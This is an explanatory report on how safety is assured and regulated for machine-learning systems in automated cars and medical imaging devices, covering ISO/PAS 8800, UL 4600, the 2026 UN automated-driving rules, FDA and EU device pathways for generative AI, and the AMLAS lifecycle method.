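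$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area where the boxes overlap}}{\text{total area that the boxes cover}}$$

This ratio, intersection over union, is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the boxes do not overlap. Mean average precision must be at least 0.90, and developers must justify why this threshold satisfies the original requirements, including the limit of 1.2 metres. The model must also reach 0.90 across set ranges of rain, fog, glare, daylight, damage to the sign and obstruction of the view.

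Developers need images for every viable combination of conditions within these ranges. Hawkins lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of daylight, obstruction and damage, which makes 1,728 combinations. His dataset has about 52,000 images of 43 types of sign. If every combination were viable, covering each type of sign once in each combination would take more than 74,000 images. The developers fill some gaps with synthetic images, using generative AI for rain and glare, and check random samples of the results. The photographs come from Germany and the system is British, so the developers also remove signs that do not appear on UK roads.

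The developers start with a model built for an automated truck, reasoning that the truck and the car encounter similar scenes. They then train many candidates and choose the one with the best balance between missed signs and false detections.

People who did not develop the model assemble the final test data, including difficult combinations such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. The model must detect stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. The chosen model maintains the required 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5 on the test's scale. Hawkins suggests that beyond that level, the developers might have to improve the model or restrict the system to lighter fog. The records from each step support claims in the assurance argument, so an assessor can trace a claim about fog back to the test results and the images used to produce them.

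### What changes for a vision-language model

A VLA that plans the car's path does not have to draw boxes around objects, so mean average precision may not apply to it. Developers could instead set a requirement for the path itself, such as a speed below 20 km/h by the time the car is 10 metres from a crossing where a parked vehicle hides the kerb. Such a requirement is more directly related to safety than one for boxes, but it is harder to specify because the right speed depends on the road, the weather and the traffic behind. If the model also writes a reasoning trace, developers have to decide whether the trace needs requirements of its own.

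Hawkins defines the road conditions through the ODD, but a VLM also receives text, which increases the number of possible inputs. The instructions "turn left after the crossing" and "take the next left" should lead to the same caution near the van. Including ten wordings of an instruction would increase the 1,728 combinations to 17,280.

A more serious difficulty is that a car maker that adapts someone else's foundation model often cannot inspect the data behind it, much of which may have nothing to do with driving. Hawkins' developers, by contrast, can check whether their images resemble those from the car's own camera. Hawkins justified reusing the truck model by arguing that both vehicles meet similar scenes. That argument does not extend to a model trained on broad data, so the car maker has to rely more heavily on its own tests of the adapted model.

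The stop-sign detector is also only one source of information for a separate decision component, which can wait for several frames before it acts. In a VLA, one model may both detect the sign and decide what to do. Engineers then have no obvious point at which to set a detection rate, and a second source of information helps only if it can affect the vehicle's path.

ISO states that ISO/PAS 8800 concentrates on machine learning but does not focus on the details of any specific method, such as deep neural networks. VLMs are deep neural networks, so the document's general principles apply to a VLM in a car, but they do not specify how to test one.

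ISO also provides no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI, such as a VLM that labels recorded scenes for training. But the document has a clause on confidence in the tools that developers use to build AI models, so the car maker still has to justify trusting the labels. It must work out for itself how to deal with errors typical of a VLM, such as fabricated pedestrians.

ISO/PAS 8800 also excludes the development of AI outside the vehicle, but it covers that AI's interactions with the vehicle. For example, if a car sends pictures of a confusing junction to a VLM in a data centre to check whether the road is clear, the document covers the risk that the car acts on a wrong or late reply. ISO suggests using the document as a reference for developing such a model if no other guidance exists. A VLM in the car that checks another model's output is within scope because the document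 also covers AI used as a safety mechanism.

### UL 4600

UL 4600, a US standard for evaluating autonomous products, covers the whole vehicle and how its operator runs it. The safety organisation UL first published it in 2020 for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case and consists mostly of topics that the case must address, with examples and common pitfalls. The topics include sensors, machine learning, maintenance, other road users, development tools and bought-in components. The safety case must therefore cover a VLM used to label data, which is a development tool, even though it does not run in the vehicle.

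The lists in UL 4600 help safety case authors notice hazards they might otherwise omit. An independent assessor checks whether the safety case covers the required topics and whether its arguments hold. The standard does not set a number of test miles or an acceptable crash rate.

Manufacturers also have to choose safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether a claim in the safety case still holds. If the claim is that the car slows down at crossings with parked vans, the indicator could be the number of times it fails to slow down per 1,000 approaches to such crossings. The manufacturer could then spot a rise in failures before anyone is hurt.

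### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), adopted a common framework for automated driving systems. It consists of UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26, because two international agreements with different members govern vehicle rules. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the two are identical and do not cover assisted driving. They would therefore not apply to XPeng's VLA, which requires constant supervision, but would apply to a driverless taxi built on the same model.

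According to UNECE's *ADS* (2026), the GTR requires the manufacturer to have a safety management system, meaning the company's own procedures for finding, assessing and reducing risks throughout a vehicle's life. For example, the procedures could set out who may stop a software release when tests show that the model misses hidden pedestrians. Safety management systems must undergo audits, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*.

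The manufacturer must also submit a safety case. A government approval authority reviews it under Regulation No. 185, while a designated assessor may do so under the GTR, depending on the country (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

Evidence for the safety case comes from virtual, track and road tests. At the crossing, a simulator can vary the position of the van and the pedestrian thousands of times. On a track, engineers can pull a dummy out from behind a real van, and road tests show how the car handles ordinary traffic. The simulator has to meet credibility criteria. For a VLA, this should mean checking that the model responds to computer-generated images as it does to real ones, because a car that brakes for every simulated pedestrian could still miss a real one.

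After launch, the manufacturer must monitor its cars and report on their performance. The cars must also record safety-relevant data. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March that the rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs, an online register of vehicle-regulation documents.

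Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's approvals, so a car approved in one country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United Nations (2026) notified the members on 30 July 2026 that the regulation will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. It would then enter into force immediately, at the end of January 2027. Thirteen of the 62 members would have to object to block it, which seems unlikely because those that voted in June did so unanimously. UN News had expected the rules to enter into force sooner, about a month after the vote.

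GTR No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement whose members, including the United States, Canada and China, do not recognise each other's approvals. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that a vote establishes a GTR and that each member is then expected to start incorporating some or all of it into national rules. A member that decides it cannot do so gives the forum its reasons in writing. The vote alone therefore does not oblige a manufacturer in any of these countries to write a safety case.

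### China and the United States

Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China's industry ministry plans to build on the GTR with more detailed technical requirements for level 3 and level 4 systems. A person must take over from a level 3 system when prompted, but a level 4 system needs no such help within its ODD. The ministry also wants more user training and information to prevent misuse. China's mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, is due to apply from 1 July 2027. Detailed requirements give manufacturers a clearer target, but they can suit one design better than another.

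The United States voted for the GTR, but its legal system makes the framework hard to adopt as written. US manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which the law requires to be objective. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supported the GTR but argued that rules on safety cases and internal procedures go beyond what those standards have traditionally covered. NHTSA has studied how 81 existing standards could apply to automated vehicles, addressing questions such as how a vehicle without ordinary driver controls can comply, but this work does not establish how well a vehicle's model must detect pedestrians.

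NHTSA is also updating its guidance on automated driving, and the proposed topics include safety cases, safety management and testing. The comment period runs until 31 July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The guidance will be voluntary, so a company could ignore its chapter on safety cases without breaking a federal rule.

### Rules for AI, but not for reasoning traces

ISO/PAS 8800 has no clause on VLMs or reasoning traces, and UL 4600 deals with machine learning in general. UNECE's summary of the GTR, NHTSA's list of the GTR's contents and the Chinese ministry's account of its own standards don't mention either VLMs or traces. AI did come up during the drafting of the GTR. In *ADS* (2025), the suppliers' association CLEPA and the manufacturers' organisation OICA proposed clarifying a statement on the use of AI.

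The rules do not name VLMs, but if a VLM helps to drive the car, the safety case has to cover it like any other component. Reasoning traces have no special status. A manufacturer that wants to use a trace as evidence, for example to show that the car slowed because of a pedestrian, has to demonstrate that the trace reflects what determined the car's path. After a crash, an authority may also have to decide whether the trace is part of the safety-relevant data that the car should have recorded.

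Governments disagree about whether AI needs its own rules. In October 2026 Japan asked the UN working group to consider requirements for end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to decisions. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan is concerned that it is difficult to see how such a system decides, reproduce its behaviour and find the cause of an accident. The Netherlands instead proposed an AI management system, which would regulate how companies handle data, development and changes, without AI-specific tests of the product. Good procedures make it more likely that someone finds a weakness, for example at crossings, but only testing the car can show how often it fails there.

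### How much evidence is enough

The UN rules largely state what the car must achieve and let the manufacturer choose how to demonstrate it. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft GTR had no single performance threshold. An expert quoted in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026) welcomes Regulation No. 185 as "technology neutral".

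This approach has practical advantages over fixed metrics and tests. A rule that required a mean average precision of 0.90 would suit the stop-sign detector but could not be applied to a VLA that outputs only a path. Developers may also tune their models to fixed tests. If every official test used a white van parked 5 metres before the crossing, a model could learn to slow for white vans and still miss pedestrians behind blue ones.

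The main objection is that nobody knows how much evidence is enough. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complained that the draft GTR had no clear benchmark for "sufficient" validation, which could leave manufacturers testing without end. It also said the careful-driver standard cannot currently be quantified. Car makers would benefit from lighter obligations, and the Alliance called the simulation rules too prescriptive in the same letter. But the two complaints are compatible, because a rule can specify the qualifications of the people who run a simulator without specifying how many simulated crossings are enough.

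In September 2026 the United Kingdom submitted a paper, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, that identifies requirements in Regulation No. 185 with no specific provisions for assessing them. Mutual recognition of approvals makes these gaps more important. If one country's authority accepts 2,000 simulated approaches to a crossing and another's would require 200,000, a manufacturer can apply to the first and sell its cars in both countries.

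Manufacturers can supply part of the missing definition of acceptable risk. Hawkins notes that ISO/PAS 8800 requires every test of an AI component to have pass and fail criteria. A manufacturer could state before testing that the car may fail to slow in at most one in 10,000 approaches to a crossing with a parked van, and explain why that rate is acceptable. An assessor could then challenge the rate, the reasoning or the choice of vans. Without a shared benchmark, assessors in different countries may still accept different rates.

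The working group can amend both UN rules during their second phase. GlobalAutoRegs gives January 2028 as the target for intermediate proposals and January 2029 as the deadline for final ones. By then, Regulation No. 185 could have been in force for two years, and the first approvals may set the benchmark in practice before the group agrees on one.

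## Acceptable risk in medical imaging

An automated car benefits its passengers, but pedestrians bear part of the risk. In medical imaging, the patient whose X-ray the software reads usually gets the benefit and bears the risk. Device regulators can therefore accept software that sometimes harms patients if it helps the same kind of patient enough to justify the harm.

### Benefit and risk for an intended use

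US regulations treat a device as safe if valid scientific evidence shows that its probable health benefits outweigh its probable risks. The device must also be effective, meaning it produces clinically significant results in a significant portion of its intended patients. Both tests apply to the device's intended use, so software that passes for one purpose can fail for another.

The invented hospital takes 10,000 emergency chest X-rays a year, and 100 of them show a pneumothorax. Suppose its radiologists miss eight of those without software. With software that marks suspicious regions, they miss only three, but its false alarms send 20 healthy patients for an unnecessary CT scan. Most doctors would probably accept the radiation and delay for those 20 patients so that five more people get treatment.

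Now suppose the hospital uses a model that drafts whole reports. Each report takes a minute less, which saves about 167 hours a year, but the radiologists now miss ten pneumothoraces instead of eight. The saved time benefits the hospital directly, but it benefits patients only if they get their results sooner or the radiologists use the time to read other images more carefully. The manufacturer needs evidence that at least one of these happens.

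Changing the intended use of a model can change both its benefit and its risk. A small hospital may have no radiologist at night, so the emergency doctor reads the X-rays alone. The model's draft reports might help this doctor more than they would help a radiologist, but the doctor is also less likely to notice when a draft is wrong.

### Three routes to the US market

The FDA sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high). DataGuidance (2024) lists three kinds of premarket review that may apply to a device that uses generative AI, which produces new content such as text.

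In a premarket notification, usually called a 510(k) after a section of the law, the manufacturer has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The two must have the same intended use. Any differences in technology must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness, and the new device must be at least as safe and effective as the predicate. If the FDA agrees, it clears the device.

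Comparing a new detector with a predicate is quick, but small losses in performance can accumulate, because the predicate may itself have been judged equivalent to an older device. If the FDA accepted a drop of one percentage point in detection at each step because it fell within the uncertainty of the tests, the sixth device in the chain could be five points worse than the first.

The de novo route is for devices of low to moderate risk that have no predicate. The FDA weighs the benefits and risks directly. If it grants the request, it creates a new type of device and sets controls for it, such as particular tests or warnings. Later products can then use the first one as a predicate, so the first report-drafting product to take this route could influence the requirements for its competitors.

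High-risk devices need premarket approval, the most demanding of the three pathways. Equivalence to an existing product is not enough, so the manufacturer must provide reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness from evidence about the device itself, usually including clinical studies.

### Why a narrow detector fits more easily

Software that marks a possible pneumothorax clearly fits this scheme. Vendors already obtain 510(k) clearance for several established types of radiology software, as Carey reports in *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*. The manufacturer of a new detector might test it on 1,000 X-rays, 200 with a pneumothorax and 800 without. If the software marks 184 of the 200, its sensitivity is 92%. If it leaves 760 of the 800 unmarked, its specificity is 95%. An FDA reviewer can compare both figures with those of a predicate device that does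 the same job.

A model that drafts reports is intended to describe everything important in the image. A pneumothorax detector has a different intended use, so it can't serve as the model's predicate. Even a large set of cleared detectors would be a poor match, because a report also compares the image with earlier ones, relates findings to each other and may recommend what to do next.

Testing is also harder, because even 20 possible findings, each present or absent, give more than a million combinations, before counting sizes, locations and wordings. High accuracy on single statements can still leave most drafts with an error. If a draft contains 15 statements, each correct 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, only about 46% of drafts are correct throughout. Many of the errors would be harmless, so the manufacturer has to show how many of the faulty drafts are dangerous.

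The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), prepared for an advisory committee, explains that generative AI can create uncertainty about the limits of a device's output and therefore about its intended use. Without a well-defined intended use, the FDA may struggle to classify the device and decide which rules apply. For example, a model intended to describe chest X-rays might also recommend a drug, which is a different medical function with different risks.

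### The FDA's discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It presents ideas and 26 questions, and the FDA took comments on them until 19 October. On its page for the paper, the FDA says that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not state what evidence the agency expects in applications. The paper also leaves open whether the FDA has the legal power to do what it discusses.

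Formal policy may be far off. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but key guidance came only years later. Until then, policy emerged from individual decisions. The same could happen with drafting software, since a manufacturer can apply through existing routes without waiting for guidance.

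#### The two risk axes

The FDA proposes charting each function of a device on two axes. One is the function's activity, meaning how strongly it directs people or how independently it acts. The other is the consequence of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* describes the four positions on the activity axis. A function can provide non-directive information, such as a score for future heart risk, or action-directing information, such as strong advice to seek emergency care. It can also take action, either under a clinician's supervision or fully autonomously.

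The paper's examples, as reported in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), show that risk depends on more than the type of activity. Advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital ranks high, even though this only provides information. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection ranks below autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

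The chest X-ray software could occupy several positions, depending on what it does:

| What the software does | Activity | Consequence of a wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts "no pneumothorax" for a radiologist to check | Informational, probably non-directive | Severe |
| Adds "immediate chest drain recommended" | Informational, action-directing | Severe |
| Orders a CT scan while a doctor supervises | Action-taking, supervised | Limited for a needless scan, severe if it fails to order an urgent one |
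| Signs and sends the report with no human review | Action-taking, fully autonomous | Severe |

The first row is open to dispute. A draft that reads "no pneumothorax" contains no instruction, but an emergency doctor may send the patient home because of it. According to Innolitics, the FDA treats directiveness as a matter of degree and judges it by substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" to a recommendation does not make it less directive. If so, a manufacturer could not move its software down the axis just by rewording the drafts.

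The FDA suggests that functions for patients may rank higher on the consequences axis because patients cannot check the output. By the same logic, a radiologist's review might lower drafting software's rank, but that rank would then depend on how carefully radiologists read the drafts.

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the axes with the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971. The comparison fits severity well but probability less well, because two drafting models with the same function share a position on the activity axis even if one misses 2% of pneumothoraces and the other 20%. The chart is therefore better suited to deciding how much evidence a manufacturer should provide than to measuring a product's risk.

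It is incomplete even for that purpose. Covington points out that the FDA does not specify the evidence for each region of the chart, or how the regions correspond to Classes I to III. It also does not make clear which functions count as medical devices.

#### Benchmarking, then clinical confirmation

Because nobody can test every open-ended input, the FDA is considering assessing devices in somewhat the same way as doctors, who sit exams and then work under supervision. The assessment would cover the final product as users receive it, not just the foundation model.

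The manufacturer would first benchmark the product on large sets of prepared cases, without using it on patients. Innolitics lists ten elements, chosen for each device according to its intended use and risk. Three concern safety: recognising emergencies, staying within the intended use and expressing appropriate uncertainty. Four cover clinical skills, including knowledge, measurement and communication. Two test whether performance stays consistent across repeated runs, different wordings and different groups of patients, and the last applies to systems that carry out multi-step tasks.

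For the chest X-ray, a benchmark could include 500 images with a pneumothorax, some of them blurred. The model would have to report the pneumothorax on the correct side in the clear images and avoid ruling it out in images too poor to judge. Running each case five times would show whether the answer changes between drafts.

According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the manufacturer would set the scoring rules and pass marks in advance. The experts who judge the answers would be independent of both the manufacturer and the foundation model's developer. The FDA would apply the same principle to a language model used as a judge. Separate ownership may not be enough in that case, because two models trained on similar reports can make the same mistake.

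Public benchmarks have further problems. A model may have seen the test images during training, the best models may all score near the maximum, or the patients in the benchmark may differ from those in the hospitals that buy the product.

Benchmarking cannot show how a product will perform in a busy department, so clinical confirmation follows. The FDA describes five approaches, in increasing order of rigour. In a retrospective evaluation, the model drafts reports for old X-rays. In a shadow deployment, it drafts reports for current patients, but the clinicians treating them do not see the drafts. The other three are staged consultations with actors, clinicians' assessments of the output on real cases, and a prospective study, which follows patients from the start and may be a randomised trial. Not every device would need a prospective study.

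A shadow deployment is safe for patients because the model's draft reports cannot affect their care. For the same reason, it cannot show whether radiologists would correct the errors in those drafts. If ten drafts wrongly rule out a pneumothorax, the deployment reveals the errors but not how many of those drafts radiologists would have signed. A product meant for use with a radiologist therefore also needs a test in which radiologists use it.

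The FDA also has to decide how well a device must perform. For outputs with no single correct answer, it suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a "median clinician in practice". The median standard resembles the average-driver standard for cars. A model that matches the median radiologist could lower the standard of care in a specialist hospital but raise it in a clinic that has no radiologist at night.

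The comparison with medical training has limits too. An exam covers a small part of what a doctor needs to know, and examiners assume that someone who passes can handle related cases. That assumption is weaker for a model, which may describe a rare disease correctly but put a common pneumothorax on the wrong side. Several of the ten elements, such as empathy and asking follow-up questions, also suit a chatbot better than an X-ray product. None of the elements that Innolitics lists specifically tests whether the output depends on the image.

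Lenz considers the two stages essentially the same as the verification and validation that device makers already carry out. Her more serious objection is that the FDA does not discuss how to derive the requirements behind the pass marks. A benchmark might require a model to report 95% of pneumothoraces, but someone still has to explain why missing one in 20 is acceptable.

#### Monitoring after launch

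The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product reaches the market in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Manufacturers could repeat the benchmarks periodically, ask independent clinicians to review a sample of real drafts, and watch for drift (a gradual change in performance as patients, equipment or software change).

Innolitics, a consultancy that sells development and regulatory services for such devices, favours reducing premarket testing in exchange for monitoring after release. It argues that a premarket study tests one version of a model on one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. This is a good argument for monitoring but a weaker one for reducing premarket testing, because an error can harm patients until someone detects it.

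Errors could also take a long time to detect. If a model wrongly reports no pneumothorax in ten of 10,000 drafts a year, and clinicians review a random 1% of the drafts, they would find about one of these errors every ten years. Reviewing the X-ray drafts of every patient whose later CT scan shows a pneumothorax would find more errors with less work, but it would still miss errors in patients who never have the scan.

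Lenz notes that earlier FDA guidance already allows postmarket data to answer some remaining questions about effectiveness, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to accept such data for this purpose. She also thinks some of the monitoring proposals may require new legal powers.

#### Master files for foundation models

Device makers, like car makers, often know little about the data used to train another company's foundation model, so the FDA suggests voluntary master files. The model's developer would give the agency confidential information, such as the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in healthcare and how the developer will announce updates. With the developer's permission, a device maker could refer to the file in its own application.

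For the X-ray product, such a file could help the FDA check whether a benchmark's public images were also in the training data, though the device maker might never see that information. Filing would not authorise the model for any medical use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026), and the device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective.

The main weakness is that filing is voluntary, and a developer that sells most of its models outside medicine has little reason to disclose how it built them. In the paper, the FDA asks what would make the files useful and how device makers could detect and respond to updates they did not choose. Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possible ways to handle such updates. For instance, a contract could require the developer to keep the old version available until the device maker has tested the new one.

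### Reactions and later proposals

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the concept of the two axes. The Chamber wants the FDA to refine the axes, use them to guide risk management and evidence requirements, and exclude software that does not meet the legal definition of a device. The Chamber represents device makers and foundation model providers, who would benefit from a narrow scope, but it also asks for patient safety and clinician oversight to be central to the rules.

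An older disagreement is about whether the FDA needs new rules. After the advisory committee's 2024 meeting, the industry group AdvaMed argued that the agency's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology called for updated routes to market, as Al-Faruque (2025) reports in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*. Each group's position partly serves its members, because manufacturers already know the current routes and radiologists would have to answer for drafts they sign.

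Two proposals have followed the paper, and neither is binding. On 13 November the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, which run the main federal health insurance programmes, published a plan for clinical AI. National Law Review's *CMS Releases Expansive Clinical Super Intelligence Roadmap* (2026) reports that the plan supports the competency-based approach and a "better than today" standard. The standard could justify a drafting model that makes errors if it makes fewer than current practice. But current practice differs between hospitals with specialists on call and those without, so the result depends on where the manufacturer makes the comparison.

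The other is a draft bill from Bill Cassidy, chairman of the Senate health committee, with comments due by 1 December. ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* (2026) reports that the bill would specify which AI health products the FDA oversees and let the agency review software changes on a rolling basis. The bill could settle some of the questions about device status that the FDA left open.

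### Three designations, but no clearance

Three drafting products received the FDA's Breakthrough designation in 2026: Cognita CXR in March, Aidoc's First Read in June and Harrison.ai's drafting software in late November. The designation gives a manufacturer more contact with the agency during development and priority in review.

To qualify, a device must have the potential to treat or diagnose a life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating condition more effectively. It must also meet at least one other criterion, such as using breakthrough technology or having no approved alternative. At this stage, the FDA assesses whether the device has a reasonable chance of providing the benefit, which the manufacturer must still prove through one of the three ordinary routes.

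Sources disagree on whether the FDA has cleared any generative AI device. In September 2026, MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics reports that the FDA cleared UpDoc, a product with a language model, through the 510(k) route in December 2025. The sources may disagree partly because they define such devices differently. Innolitics describes UpDoc as a conversation system built around a fixed medical protocol, so the language model talks to the patient but does not make medical decisions freely.

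UpDoc is a weak precedent for drafting software, because such software's medical output is the model's own sentences. Neither account identifies an authorised product that drafts whole radiology reports, but both concern the United States, so such a product could be authorised elsewhere.

### When a model becomes a device

A hospital or software company can buy a VLM and fine-tune it, which means training it further on its own X-rays and reports. In August 2026 Mosaic Clinical Technologies petitioned the FDA over when a VLM sold for fine-tuning already counts as a medical device. The answer determines whether the seller needs FDA authorisation or whether only the company that finishes the product does.

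According to the FDA's 2024 paper, developers do not generally intend foundation models to be medical devices, although some applications that other companies build from them meet the legal definition of one. The developers' position is reasonable for a general model that can describe both holiday photographs and X-rays.

The case is less clear for a model trained specifically to write radiology reports. Suppose a company advertises that a hospital can fine-tune its model on 500 local reports and start drafting the same week. The fine-tuning may change little beyond the style, and the ability to recognise a pneumothorax comes almost entirely from the seller's model. If only the hospital counts as the manufacturer, it must prove the safety of a model it did not build and may lack the staff to test. US law determines intended use partly from what a seller says and does, so a label reading "for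 further development only" should not be enough to decide who counts as the manufacturer.

Regulators also have good reasons to wait for the finished product. Fine-tuning can improve or damage a model, so tests of the unfinished version may reveal little about the one used in patient care. The FDA's discussion paper likewise focuses evaluation on the final product. Requiring authorisation for every adaptable medical model could also burden researchers who share models but never offer them for patient care.

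Mosaic has a commercial interest in the outcome. It belongs to Radiology Partners, a large US radiology group, and owns Cognita, whose drafting product is already in the Breakthrough programme. A strict rule would require competitors that sell unfinished models to go through FDA review too, and a loose one would give Mosaic another way to sell its own technology.

A workable boundary would depend on what the seller claims and how much adjustment the model still needs. A company that sells a model for drafting chest X-ray reports, and expects only minor local adjustment, is effectively selling a drafting device, whereas a company that sells a general image model is not, even if a customer later turns it into one.

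### Device law and the AI Act in the EU

The EU's Medical Device Regulation also requires manufacturers to weigh a device's risks against its benefit to the patient. It places software that informs diagnosis or treatment in Class IIa by default, in Class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health, and in Class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A missed pneumothorax can kill, which suggests Class III, but a manufacturer may argue for a lower class because the radiologist makes the final decision. In all three classes, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the product before the manufacturer can sell it.

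The EU's AI Act adds requirements to those of device law. An AI system is high-risk under the Act if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires assessment by a notified body. Software that drafts radiology reports will normally meet both conditions. Its manufacturer then has duties on training data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The Act lets the manufacturer combine the documentation for both laws, and the notified body checks both sets of requirements in one procedure.

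These high-risk duties apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028, after a 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them by a year. They apply earlier, from 2 December 2027, to uses that the Act lists separately, such as recruitment and the triage of emergency patients. A product that both drafts reports and decides which emergency patients doctors see first might therefore have to comply by the earlier date. During the delay, the Medical Device Regulation still requires drafting software to be assessed before it is sold.

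The AI Act also covers some foundation models directly. The developer of a general-purpose model must tell companies that build on it about the model's capabilities and limits, although the Act exempts many open-source models from this duty. The EU rule gives this information to the device maker, whereas the FDA's master files would be voluntary and confidential. But a model trained only to describe X-rays may not count as general-purpose, in which case its buyer would have to obtain the same information by contract.

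## Assurance through the development lifecycle

Rules for cars and medical devices leave manufacturers to produce most of the safety evidence. Lifecycle assurance means producing that evidence at every step of development, from the first safety requirements to the model's use in the product, rather than only after the product is finished. For the car at the crossing, the evidence would include how many half-hidden pedestrians the training images contain, why the developers chose one model over another, and who could see the test images.

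If the finished car slows down in 990 of 1,000 test approaches, that result does not show whether the developers tuned the model on those same approaches, or whether the ten failures come from a gap in the training data. Development records can help answer both questions. They can also reveal a poor requirement before anyone spends months training a model to meet it.

*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) reports that engineers have often built safety cases as a final step, sometimes to document decisions they had already made. A safety case built that late cannot improve those decisions. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes a safety case as a document that developers maintain from the start of development until the system goes out of service.

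### The six stages of AMLAS

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), from the University of York, sets out a detailed method for lifecycle assurance, with six stages that run in parallel with development. Each stage produces one part of the safety case, and developers return to earlier stages when the results fall short.

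| Stage | Main input | Main output | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Safety requirements for the whole system, and descriptions of the system, its environment and the component | Safety requirements for the component | The component meets its share of the system's safety requirements in the defined environment. |
| Safety requirements | The component's safety requirements | Measurable requirements for the model, and the results of checking them | The model's requirements preserve the intent of the component's requirements, and the model meets them. |
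| Data management | The model's requirements | Data requirements and three datasets | The data are sufficient for developing and verifying the model. |
| Model learning | The model's requirements, development data and internal test data | A model, a development log and internal test results | The developers built and selected the model appropriately. |
| Verification | The model, its requirements and verification data | Verification results and a log | The model meets each requirement on inputs that played no part in its development. |
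| Deployment | The model, the system's safety requirements and a set of operating scenarios | Integration test results and a log of erroneous behaviour | The component still meets its safety requirements inside the finished system. |

During scoping, engineers decide how much of the system's safety depends on the model. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a component must identify pedestrians on or near a crossing, in their correct positions, when the car is 50 metres away. The requirement can be less strict if radar or a human provides a backup, but if the backup is a human, engineers have to allow for automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

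Developers then translate the requirement into performance targets for the model, such as locating a person to within 5 pixels and detecting people with an accuracy of at least 0.93. Before training anything, they can check these targets by simulating a car that meets them exactly. If the simulated car still hits pedestrians, the targets are wrong.

The data requirements cover four properties, including relevance and completeness. Relevant data match the intended use, so aerial photographs do not belong in the training set for a car's front camera. Complete data cover the conditions the system will meet, such as sunlight, cloud and street lighting.

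Accuracy concerns the labels as well as the images. In a study by Krause and colleagues, cited in the guidance, the same model made 30% fewer errors after retinal specialists settled disputed labels by adjudication instead of majority vote. Balance concerns how often each feature appears. In the guidance's example, 93.6% of the training data for a DeepMind model that predicts kidney injury came from men, although doctors would use the model for women too.

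Developers train candidate models on the development data and compare them on the internal test data. A more independent team keeps the verification data from the developers, who might otherwise correct the model's errors on those particular images without fixing the general weakness. The verification team looks for realistic conditions in which the model fails. It can also use mathematical proof, but proofs about images tend to be narrow. For example, a proof that small changes to the pixels of one photograph cannot alter the result shows little about how the model performs in rain.

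At the deployment stage, engineers plan for the remaining errors. For example, a pedestrian who disappears from the model's output for a few frames has probably not left the road, so the system can keep tracking her. The developers repeat this stage whenever they update the component.

AMLAS doesn't set a level of acceptable risk, and it assumes that the hazard analysis behind the system's requirements is correct. If that analysis overlooks parked vans, a team can complete all six stages without using any images of them. It also focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples before it goes into use.

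### What a complete application involves

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete AMLAS safety case, published with the software and data. SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator. Because it contains no VLM, it is a useful benchmark for how much work AMLAS takes when the developers control everything.

SMIRK's radar detects an object and estimates the time to collision. If this is less than four seconds, a detection model checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second model, the anomaly detector, rejects objects that do not resemble the training data, because braking hard for something harmless can also be fatal. The car brakes if the object passes these checks and meets a few simple rules.

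SMIRK's ODD is a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h. The road has no other traffic and no objects except at most one pedestrian, so the crossing with the parked van is outside the ODD.

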